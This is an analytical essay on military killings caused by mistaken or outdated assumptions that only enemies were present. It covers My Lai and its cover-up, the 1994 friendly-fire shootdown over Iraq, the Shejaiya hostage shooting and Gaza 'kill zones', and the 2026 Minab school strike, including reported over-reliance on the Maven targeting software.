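
### The order to count the dead

Colonel Oran Henderson, who had taken command of the brigade the day before the attack, had seen some of the bodies from the air. At about 1530 on 16 March he ordered C Company back through My Lai (4) to find out the number, ages and sexes of the dead and how they had died. With the bodies still on the ground, this would have directly tested the claim that only the enemy had been there.

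Medina objected to going back. Koster, who was listening on the radio, asked what the order was for. Medina told him that 20 to 28 civilians had died. Koster cancelled the order, and nobody went back to count the dead. Koster and Henderson later said this exchange took place on another day, and Koster connected it with a shortage of helicopters, but the inquiry found that it happened that afternoon.

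The official figures were also suspicious. The task force reported 128 enemy dead but only three captured weapons. It had first recorded 69 of the dead as killed inside My Lai (4), but by the time that entry reached the division, someone had attributed the deaths to artillery and changed their location to a point 600 metres away. The inquiry suspected that this was done deliberately to avoid questions, since 83 deaths from small arms in one hamlet, with hardly any weapons captured and no American losses, would have looked strange.

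### Henderson's investigation and the Vietnamese letters

Koster gave the investigation of Thompson's allegations to Henderson, whose own brigade had carried out the attack. Henderson spoke to Thompson and two other airmen. He then asked some C Company soldiers, as a group, whether they had seen any atrocities, and by his account they said no. He told Koster that artillery and gunships had accidentally killed 20 civilians and that Thompson's charges were baseless. The inquiry called his investigation "little more than a pretense".

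American commanders had another chance to find out from local officials. The chief of Son My village reported the killings to the district chief, who wrote to the province chief on 28 March and again on 11 April. In his second letter, the district chief passed on the allegation that US troops had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. He wrote that, if true, this was an act of insane violence. Copies reached American advisers, and Koster and Henderson discussed the allegations with the province chief.

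Koster responded by telling Henderson to put his earlier findings in writing. In a two-page report, Henderson left out Thompson and dismissed the allegations as Viet Cong propaganda. He attached a statement, with the signature removed, in which an American adviser had written that the district chief did not take the matter seriously. The Viet Cong were broadcasting an account of the massacre, full of insults and calls to shoot Americans, which made the charge easier to dismiss. But the broadcast was right that most of the dead were women and children.

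### What the inquiry found

Peers and his team concluded that the massacre resulted mainly from the orders given within the task force. Each level of command had embellished Barker's order and the intelligence behind it, until the soldiers falsely believed Son My was an armed camp "largely devoid of civilian inhabitants". The inquiry criticised Medina for saying that nearly all civilians would be at market and that anyone left would be Viet Cong or a sympathiser. It found that his statement had directly contributed to the killing.

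The inquiry also found that people at every level of command in the division had helped suppress the facts, knowingly or not. Koster and his deputy, Brigadier General George Young, probably believed that they were concealing 20 to 28 accidental deaths. Henderson had deliberately deceived them. In the inquiry's view, any serious attempt to question the witnesses at the time would have brought out the whole story.

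Some of the faults were in the Army's procedures. Soldiers had to report war crimes to their commanding officer, and the rules gave them no clear alternative if he was involved. Training on unlawful orders was poor, and the written guidance was so obscure that only a lawyer could interpret it. The inquiry recommended that the Army consider changing its directives and training on both points.

### Was Son My a free-fire zone?

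Lieutenant Colonel William Guinn, a US adviser in the province, read a translated report that 427 people had died in the village. According to The Nation, he testified that he had not believed the report, and that even if it were true, he would not have considered the deaths a war crime because the area was a free-fire zone.

Son My was probably not an official free-fire zone. The inquiry obtained no South Vietnamese directive specifically about Son My, and found only that local officials treated the area as a free-fire zone "for all practical purposes". The district chief still had to approve artillery fire there, which would have been unnecessary in a formal zone, but he checked only that South Vietnamese troops were at a safe distance. Officials considered the remaining villagers to be at least Viet Cong sympathisers who had chosen to accept the danger. The inquiry nevertheless held that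 the rules of engagement applied there.

### Porter's criticism of the report

The inquiry concluded that the rules from Westmoreland's headquarters had consistently protected civilians. Porter disputes this in Common Dreams in 2008 and in The Nation ten years later. His main evidence is that the inquiry's summary of Directive 525-3 omitted the exception for Viet Cong bases.

He is right that the inquiry's summary omits the exception. MACV put it in the same sentence as the rule that zones should exclude populated areas, and the summary stops just before it. The omission matters because the Viet Cong had controlled Son My since 1964, which made it the sort of place the exception was likely to cover.

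Porter also argues that the directive's concern for civilians extended only to places under temporary Viet Cong control. The directive does warn against unnecessary force in areas "temporarily controlled by the VC". But its annex instructs commanders to assure villagers that Viet Cong domination would not last, without distinguishing old strongholds from new ones. The word "temporarily" may therefore reflect confidence in victory more than an intent to limit the warning to certain villages.

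Other documents support the inquiry's view of policy. The 1968 campaign plan for the region, which the inquiry quoted, warned that civilians in Viet Cong areas might be living there against their will, and that troops should not treat them as enemies. Henderson's brigade had issued a stricter regulation less than seven weeks before the massacre. It allowed soldiers to fire at a fleeing person only if a uniform, military equipment or a weapon identified that person as an enemy, and only after trying to make them halt. These rules plainly forbade the killings in My Lai (4).

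The inquiry's favourable verdict on policy was sound for infantry who met villagers face to face. It was too generous for artillery gunners who never saw them, because although the inquiry reported that commanders could sometimes attack a village without warning, it did not report that planners could put inhabited Viet Cong bases inside strike zones.

Porter suggests that Peers protected Westmoreland because he hoped for command of the Eighth Army in South Korea. His source is a 2008 interview with Jerome Walsh, one of the inquiry's two civilian lawyers, who was recalling a conversation from almost four decades earlier. Robert MacCrate, the other lawyer, wrote in 1970 that the report fairly recorded what the team had found. Whatever his hopes, Peers had enough reason to quote the directive in full because he was judging the policies of the general who had appointed him and was still his superior.

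### What happened to those named

The report listed 30 people. Goldstein and colleagues calculate that by November 1974 the military courts had convicted only Calley. They had acquitted three others, including Medina and Henderson, and the Army had dropped charges against twelve before trial, including Koster. The Army reduced Koster to brigadier general and withdrew a medal, and it censured Young. Calley's sentence was cut from life to 20 years and then to ten, and by late 1975 he was on parole.

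Goldstein and colleagues thought weak evidence and the difficulty of litigation could not explain this record. They proposed giving war crimes cases to a body outside the military. They also argued that the Army should reward soldiers who refuse unlawful orders, as it rewards other acts of courage, because a legal defence alone would persuade few people to disobey in combat.

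## The 1994 shootdown of two US helicopters over northern Iraq

On the morning of 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. They believed no friendly aircraft could be there because the written rules barred them from the area until fighters had searched it.

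Here the people assumed to be absent were on the pilots' own side, and the military had spent heavily on ways to recognise them. The F-15 pilots could use a flight schedule, visual identification, electronic identification, radios and a radar aircraft monitoring the area from Turkey.

### The sweep rule and the helicopters

The United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq, after the Iraqi army had crushed their uprising. The coalition banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel, and its fighter jets patrolled this no-fly zone from Incirlik air base in Turkey. The Black Hawks flew from another Turkish base, Diyarbakir, and carried people and supplies to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq, and to Kurdish villages.

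*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a rule in the Airspace Control Order, the operation's rulebook for aircrews. Each day, fighters had to "sanitize" the zone, or search it for hostile aircraft, before any other aircraft could enter. The rule protected slower aircraft from ambush. It also implied that the first fighters of the day would meet no friendly aircraft, so being there was itself a sign of hostility, as in Vietnam's free-fire zones.

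In practice, the helicopters did not wait for the sweep. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* (2002), commanders had made an official exception because the helicopters went to Zakhu so often, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Major Dawn Eflein, citing testimony to the Air Force investigation, reports in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that neither the Army pilots nor the radar crew knew the rule covered helicopters. The Army had even flown to Zakhu on days when no fighters were flying. The two accounts differ on how formal the exemption was, but in both the Army pilots were following the rules as they had received them.

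The operation's July 1991 plan had made the ground commander responsible for fitting helicopter flights into the daily schedule. He left that September, when most of the ground troops withdrew, and nobody took over the task. Many officers came to think of the helicopters as separate from Operation Provide Comfort.

For more than two years this caused no accident. The helicopters usually stayed near the border, and the order kept them below 400 feet and fighters above 10,000. But in October 1993 helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. Leveson and colleagues take this from a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown. Each radar lock was evidence that fighters and helicopters were meeting in the same airspace, but the Army helicopters got new radios only after the shootdown.

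### What the pilots had on paper

The first check was the Air Tasking Order, the daily list of flights. It gave the helicopters' flying time only as "as required", because the Army decided its trips from day to day. Read literally, that meant a helicopter might be in the zone at any hour. But the F-15 pilots flew with a shorter sheet strapped to the knee. As Eflein explains, whoever prepared it left out the helicopter line because it contained nothing useful. The sheet therefore didn't warn the pilots that helicopters might be there.

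Pilots of F-16s, the other main US fighter in the operation, did receive the helicopter schedules. Their squadron leader had gone out of his way to get them because F-16s sometimes flew low. The task force commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, flew F-16s himself and attended their briefings, so he assumed that every squadron had the same information. He also rode in the Black Hawks as a passenger and thought the radar crew was tracking them well. He had the authority to fix the problem but saw no sign of it.

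Shortly before entering Iraq, the lead F-15 pilot radioed the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the radar aircraft who represented the operation's commanders. The officer told him that nothing relevant had changed since his briefing. Such an update covers only changes, so it could not correct a briefing that had left out the helicopters.

### What the radar crew knew

The radar aircraft, an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), was a converted Boeing 707 with a mission crew of about 19. At 0654 the Black Hawks radioed the crew that they were leaving Zakhu for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a city deep in the zone. They were taking a new commander there to meet United Nations and Kurdish representatives. The controller who took the call handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone. He did not know what Lima meant and did not look it up, so he thought the helicopters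 would stay near the border.

He should have handed the helicopters over to the zone controller, but AWACS crews did not normally do this for helicopters. The zone controller therefore did not know they were there when the F-15s arrived.

When the Black Hawks flew into the mountains, their signals faded, but the computer kept moving their symbol along its last known course. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a later book by Nancy Leveson, a professor of system safety at MIT, the crew's surveillance officer then put an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. At 0721, one minute after the F-15s had entered the zone, the first controller deleted the symbol.

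The senior director later told a court martial that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed, and that they did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture. But deleting the symbol made the picture worse, because the crew had been unsure where two friendly helicopters were and their screens now did not show the helicopters at all.

A minute later, the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he saw nothing. When the pilot reported it again, the controller answered "hits there", meaning a radar return. By then the AWACS was also receiving the helicopters' friendly identification signals. Eflein notes that the proper reply would have been "paints there", which would have indicated to the pilots that the aircraft was probably friendly.

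The crew were on their first mission together and had done only one of their two required simulator sessions. Their commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Two experienced instructors were on board to help them with local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and nap.

### Codes and radios

Coalition aircraft carried transponders that answered an electronic query with a code. In one mode, the code was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the zone. The Black Hawks were still sending 42 inside the zone, as Army crews routinely did. The lead pilot checked for 52 and got no friendly reply. He then tried another, encrypted mode and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. Further attempts by both pilots also failed.

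The helicopters were sending the right codes in a third mode, which identified each aircraft individually. The F-15 pilots did not have those codes because their sheet did not list the helicopters.

The Air Force's investigators concluded that the identification check in the first mode failed because the helicopters were transmitting the wrong code. A later Air Force task force disagreed, finding that with the settings the pilots described, the fighters' equipment should have displayed any reply in that mode, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' signals at the same time, and nobody has established why the fighters were not.

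A friendly reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. Suppose, for illustration, that American helicopters in the zone outnumbered Iraqi ones by 20 to 1, and that one American helicopter in ten failed to reply because of a wrong code, a mountain or a fault. For each Iraqi helicopter, which would never reply, there would be

20 × 1/10 = 2

silent American ones. A silent helicopter would then be American two times out of three. A pilot who is certain that no American helicopters are present will conclude that it is hostile after the first failed query. Repeating the query adds little, since a helicopter with the wrong code will fail the same test every time.

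A radio call could also have identified the Black Hawks, but they were still on the frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone, so they could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them. Changing frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s used radios that hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming. The F-15 pilots had to switch to an ordinary mode to reach aircraft without such radios, but the Black Hawk was not on the Airspace Control Order's list of aircraft types for which they should do this. One of the two helicopters did have a compatible radio, but the air staff had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it because some Army helicopters lacked compatible radios.

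### The visual pass and the shots

The rules required the pilots to look at the aircraft before firing. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, some 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above. He told GAO that he looked for three or four seconds. The wingman passed about 2,000 feet away and looked for two or three seconds.

The Black Hawks were dark green, while Iraqi Hinds were desert tan, and each Black Hawk carried six American flags measuring two feet by three. But the Black Hawks had external fuel tanks that resembled a Hind's weapon mounts. The fighter pilots had trained on ground-level photographs of Black Hawks without these tanks.

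The lead pilot told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag. He thought the helicopters were Iraqi because of where they were flying, but acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. The visual pass was supposed to establish whether the helicopters were hostile, and he had partly decided this from their location.

The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman replied "tally two", and later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took the reply as agreement. At 0730, eight minutes after his first report, he fired a radar-guided missile at the rear helicopter from about four nautical miles. The wingman then destroyed the other helicopter on the lead pilot's instruction.

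The Airspace Control Order also required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, who could stop an attack, but they had not done so. He overheard them and was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap, but he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon. They had no need to hurry, because the helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone at about 130 knots. The mission director, who supervised the day's flights from the ground, said the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters inside the no-fly zone.

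### The Air Force investigation and the GAO review

An Air Force board under Major General James Andrus took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported on 27 May 1994. Andrus blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force, continued with the failure to integrate helicopter flights and the radar crew's mistakes, and ended with the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters. In his opinion, which GAO reprinted, the lead pilot had acted "within the specified ROE" (rules of engagement).

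Eflein questions this. The rules required a positive identification, and the board itself thought the pilots had passed too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. She also argues that the rules may have been too broad, because pilots understood that they could destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel, whatever it was doing. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the same rules as cautious and designed to slow down a confrontation. That describes the written procedure fairly well, but the board found that some crews understood it too simply. Eflein's alternative, a rule allowing pilots to fire only at aircraft that acted hostile, would probably have saved the Black Hawks even after the pilots misidentified them.

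GAO began its review after the victims' families and others raised concerns at a congressional hearing in August 1995. It found that the board had investigated extensively, but that its report did not mention the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element and wrongly stated that this officer had no authority to make decisions. The report also contained Andrus's mistaken conclusion that the helicopters' code was to blame for the missing reply.

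GAO examined discipline more closely than the board had. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's decisions were final. The board never learned of this instruction. Pilkington also thought rivalry with F-16 pilots had made the F-15 pilots in the shootdown hasty, because F-16s had made the operation's only shootdown of an enemy aircraft and two more F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

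The board's senior legal adviser answered that the missed report was not a significant cause because the Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept. That is reasonable as far as the intercept goes, but a direct report would also have told the Command Element that the pilots were about to fire and given him a clear opportunity to stop them. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a report would have changed the outcome, and it accepted the board's chain of events.

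The Air Force investigated 14 officers but court-martialled only the senior director, who was acquitted. It dropped charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty against the wingman, and both pilots received letters of reprimand. Six days after the 1995 hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff added critical letters to seven officers' files and barred both pilots from flying duty for three years. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced these cases, but it could not rule this out because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had handled them.

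### Practical drift and missing controls

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he explains the shootdown by "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. Rules for a large operation have to cover its most dangerous moments, which are rare. On ordinary days, each unit finds that some rules take time and seem to achieve nothing, so it adopts habits that suit its own work but still expects other units to follow the rules as written. This becomes dangerous when two units suddenly depend on each other, as the fighters and helicopters did that morning. The F-15 pilots relied on the written sweep rule, while the Army and the radar crew relied on local practice.

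Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Whoever is in charge of a hazardous activity has to enforce limits, which she calls safety constraints, and needs an accurate picture of what is happening and feedback to keep it up to date. One constraint here was that fighter pilots must know who is in the zone at all times. She examines each level, from the pilots up to the European command, to find out why nobody enforced it. Pilkington, for example, had no formal audit system, so he relied on what he happened to see in F-16 briefings.

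Leveson and colleagues also disagree with Snook on details such as why the helicopters were not handed over. They say he attributes this to a faulty computer terminal that had disrupted communication between the two controllers. They object that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. Their objection is convincing about the handover itself, but they accept that the controllers might have talked more about the aircraft in the area if they had been in their usual seats.

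Snook better explains why experienced people accepted the arrangement. Keeping helicopters with one controller saved work on short trips near the border, and the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record was weak evidence about the safety of a flight deep into the zone, but it gave nobody a reason to return to the written procedure.

Leveson better explains the problems that did not come from drift, such as the incompatible radios. If commanders officially exempted the helicopters from the sweep, that was a decision, and the failure was that nobody told the pilots who depended on the rule. Her approach also makes it easier to identify repairs, such as giving someone the ground commander's old task. Its weakness is that, after an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a control that would have prevented it.

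Neither theory fully accounts for the pilots' haste. They had read the rule about reporting intercepts, and the director of operations had repeated it to their community days before. GAO's evidence about discipline and rivalry is more relevant to their haste, though much of it comes from officials who had to defend their own part in the failure. Leveson and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine the pilots' motives, because the pilots faced possible homicide charges and their accounts changed within about a week.

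### What changed afterwards

Commanders began making changes the next day. They added helicopter flight times to the daily order and equipped Black Hawk flights with radios that could reach the fighters. Every aircraft now needed spoken confirmation that its encrypted identification worked before it entered the zone. Crews painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades to make them easier to recognise from above. Commanders also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, which gave friendly helicopters some protection even if every attempt to identify them failed.

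The task force got the experienced F-15 pilot that Pilkington had requested for its staff several times before the shootdown. By October 1994 the Air Force had recertified all AWACS crews, and by August 1996 it had increased their number from 28 to 40. It also improved its training in recognising aircraft by sight.

The Air Force's task force concluded in September 1994 that the shootdown did not point to a wider problem in the service. But a team that assessed the operation itself in mid-1994 made more than 40 recommendations, and a second team made 166 more in October 1995.

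## Outdated or unshared information in Gaza and Minab

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza shot dead three Israeli hostages who were approaching them with a white flag. Over the previous five days, other Israeli troops had seen or heard Hebrew calls for help nearby. On 28 February 2026, at least one US missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American databases still listed the site as military, although a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base for more than eight years.

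### The shooting in Shejaiya

Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, all in their twenties, were abducted from Israel during Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. By December they were in Shejaiya, a neighbourhood of Gaza City where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were searching buildings for fighters and weapons. *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023) gives the army's account of how they died.

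A soldier saw three figures, took them for a threat and fired, killing two. The third fled. The men were shirtless, presumably to show that they carried no explosives, and one was waving the flag, but The Times of Israel's *‘We failed in our mission,’ IDF chief acknowledges* notes that the soldier had only a limited view of them. Commanders ordered their men to hold fire while they identified the survivor. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard someone shout "help" in Hebrew, repeated the order and called him out. When he emerged, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

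Senior commanders knew that there were hostages in Shejaiya. They had prevented strikes on places where they suspected hostages were held, and had special forces ready in every combat zone in case a unit identified a building with hostages inside. These precautions depended on hostages being indoors and under guard until a rescue team arrived. The inquiry found that troops were not sufficiently aware that hostages might approach them on foot or be found while they were routinely clearing a building. Soldiers were therefore working on the assumption that nobody walking towards them was a hostage.

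### Why the calls for help changed nothing

The inquiry lists three signs that hostages were close by.

| Date | Sign | How the troops explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | A note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas member's identity card | An attempt to lure them into an ambush |
| 10 December | Voices in a building calling "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew | An attempt to draw them into a building that engineers suspected was full of explosives |
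| 14 December | "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" written on signs on a building, filmed by a drone | A trap, because barrels like those in other booby-trapped areas stood nearby |

The voices came from the hostages. A reconnaissance battalion had sent a dog into the building to search for explosives, and gunmen inside shot it. The soldiers heard the hostages' cries during the battle that followed, but withdrew and called in tank and helicopter fire. The hostages survived, and probably escaped once their guards were dead. The dog's camera recorded their voices but not their faces. Troops recovered the camera only after the shooting on 15 December, so the recording confirmed what soldiers had heard five days earlier but came too late to serve as a warning.

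Suspicion was reasonable, because Hamas had used such tricks before. But the troops seem to have judged each sign separately, and a sign that is probably a trap on its own may still add up to a serious warning when combined with others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three had an 80 per cent chance of being bait, and that these chances were independent. The chance that all three were bait would be

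0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so the odds that at least one was genuine would be almost even. The chances were not really independent, since a fighter who plants one false message may well plant another. But the messages also became more specific, and the last one gave the right number of hostages.

Nobody could put all three signs together because the units had not shared them. The final signs were 200 metres from where the men died. Ynetnews reports that the two brigades operating in the area failed to share critical information, and that the inquiry found faults at every level up to the General Staff body responsible for hostages.

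The troops also focused on whether to enter the building, where a wrong guess could kill them. A commander who thought the signs were probably bait could have stayed outside and still told every nearby company that unarmed men approaching might be hostages, which would have exposed no one to an ambush.

### What the inquiry concluded about orders and responsibility

The Chief of the General Staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the deaths were preventable. The men had not moved threateningly and were holding up a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. According to Michigan Public (2023), the preliminary report had already found that the soldiers broke the army's rules of engagement. Halevi nevertheless said that the soldiers had acted without malice, and correctly as they understood the situation at that moment.

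These judgements are consistent only if much of the fault lay in what the soldiers had been led to expect. Halevi partly accepted this. He called for better communication in both directions between the hostage command and the brigades, and ordered commanders to give troops photographs of the hostages and information about where they might be. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army would take no immediate action against the soldiers, despite the clear breach of the rules. According to Ynetnews, the decision covered everyone involved, at least until the war was over.

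Photographs of hostages would help soldiers recognise them, but would not protect a Palestinian who came out of a building also carrying a white flag. Only Halevi's more general instruction, to stop and examine before firing when there is no immediate threat, protects both. A few days after the shooting, he had told troops not to fire on Gazans who came forward with a white flag to surrender.

### Areas where soldiers said anyone could be shot

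The army discovered its mistake in Shejaiya because soldiers searching the area afterwards suspected that the dead were hostages and sent the bodies to Israel for identification. The army was much less likely to check the bodies of Palestinians killed by mistake in this way. Other soldiers have described parts of Gaza where troops took a person's presence as proof of hostility, much as US forces had in Vietnam's free-fire zones.

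In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz interviewed soldiers and defence officials and reported that units were operating "kill zones" whose edges Palestinians could not see. One reserve officer said that in practice a terrorist was anyone the army had killed in the areas where its forces operated. That December the paper published testimony from the Netzarim corridor, a strip the army had cleared across Gaza to separate the north from the south. Soldiers and officers said troops there shot anyone who crossed a certain line. One officer said the zone extended as far as a sniper could see. Another said that of 200 people the army had announced as dead militants, only ten were confirmed as known Hamas members.

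In April 2025, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, published similar accounts from the buffer zone inside Gaza's border. Some of the soldiers said they were to kill adult men, but fired at women and children to drive them away.

The army rejected the Netzarim allegations and said that its operations there followed structured procedures and orders approved at the highest ranks. Its denial and the soldiers' accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a written order can require a threat before soldiers fire while a local commander tells his men that everyone past a certain building is one. The witnesses were mostly anonymous and were not a representative sample of the troops who served there. Their accounts are good evidence that some units worked this way and that some officers knew it, but they cannot establish how many units did or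 how many of the dead were civilians. The army's own count cannot settle the number of civilian dead either if, as the Netzarim witness said, units reported people as militants without identifying them.

### The yellow line

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a boundary called the yellow line, which left them holding just over half of Gaza. The defence minister, Israel Katz, warned that they would fire on anyone who violated it.

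On 17 October, a week into the ceasefire, Israeli troops fired on a vehicle in Gaza City carrying members of the Abu Shaaban family. Gaza's civil defence agency said that 11 people died, seven of them children. The army said that the vehicle had crossed the yellow line and kept approaching after warning shots. Neither side disputes that the vehicle was near the line, but they disagree about whether it posed a threat. The army began putting up yellow concrete markers only a few days later, so nothing on the ground showed the driver where the line ran.

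The markers did not entirely solve the problem. BBC journalists compared pictures of them with published maps and found that some stood hundreds of metres deeper inside Gaza than the maps showed. A family relying on the map could have been on the wrong side of the markers. In late November an Israeli drone killed two young brothers near Khan Younis. Relatives said they were gathering firewood. The army said it had struck two suspects who had crossed the line, acted suspiciously and approached its troops.

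In both cases the army's justification cited a threat as well as a location, which is closer to what the law requires than location alone. But the location may have influenced what the troops saw as a threat, as it may have for the F-15 pilots over Iraq.

By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 400 people killed since the ceasefire began. That total includes people killed by air strikes far from the boundary, so it is not a count of those killed for crossing it. In December the army's new chief, Eyal Zamir, called the yellow line a new border. If troops held it for a long time, more people would have reason to approach it, because their homes and fields were on the other side.

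### Who hit the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The missiles struck on the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, while classes were in session.

The best estimate of the death toll is a little over 150. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the mission's figures as more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports 157 dead, including 123 children, and notes that the local prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media gave higher figures, which news organisations have reported inconsistently. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports 168 dead, while Egypt Independent reports 168 children and 14 adults. There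 is still no agreed list of the victims.

The evidence that the United States fired is strong. Within two weeks, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States responsible and the military had opened a formal investigation, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the preliminary finding with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, and Shalev points out that no other country in the war was firing Tomahawks.

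Even so, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by September 2026. In March President Trump blamed Iran, calling its munitions "very inaccurate". He later said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from an attack on the base next door. It therefore ruled out a stray missile, which would be a different kind of failure from a wrong record.

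### A record that had outlived the facts

The building was once inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International analysed satellite images and dated the wall separating the building from the base to between 2013 and 2016. According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

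None of this changed the entry in the target database. According to Bloomberg, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. According to The New York Times (2026), one reason nobody else had re-examined the site was that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

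The planners may have had a more general warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. These warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If the sources are right, the planners knew that some of their records were too old to trust, although they did not know that this site was a school.

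US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. At that scale, even a very good database will produce mistakes. If one entry in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, 1,000 targets would include one such building on average.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have provided a second check, but their teams across the Defense Department had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

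The information needed to correct the record was public, and checking it would not have taken unusual effort. If an analyst needed an hour per target to find a recent satellite image and search the map for a school, 25 analysts could check a thousand targets in a 40-hour week. Some sites would take longer, and a school without a playground or a website would be harder to recognise, but this one was easy to recognise. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt it.

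### The evidence about AI

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its use throughout the campaign. The site at Minab was already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

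The false label therefore predated Maven's part in the strike. There is no public evidence that software mistook a school for a base. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI for the error, and the reports about the 2019 note are consistent with that.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg only that some staff at Central Command had relied on Maven too much. These staff expected it to flag old or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. If so, Maven contributed by giving them false reassurance, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the records had been checked. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target,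 and these have reportedly caught some errors.

Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. In one, staff wrongly assumed that the software would warn them about old data. In the other, officials disregarded warnings. Both could be true if they concern different programs or people, but it is unclear from the public reports whether they do.

Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

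### What the inquiries have and have not published

The Pentagon's investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April 2026, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson still described the matter as under investigation.

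Almost everything known about the internal causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Anyone with the satellite images can check the age of the walls, but the public cannot check who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen, or whether anyone overrode a warning. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked in March whether Maven had helped to identify the school, and the Pentagon had given no public answer by September.

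That month, the UN mission, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion about precautions. The White House dismissed the Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

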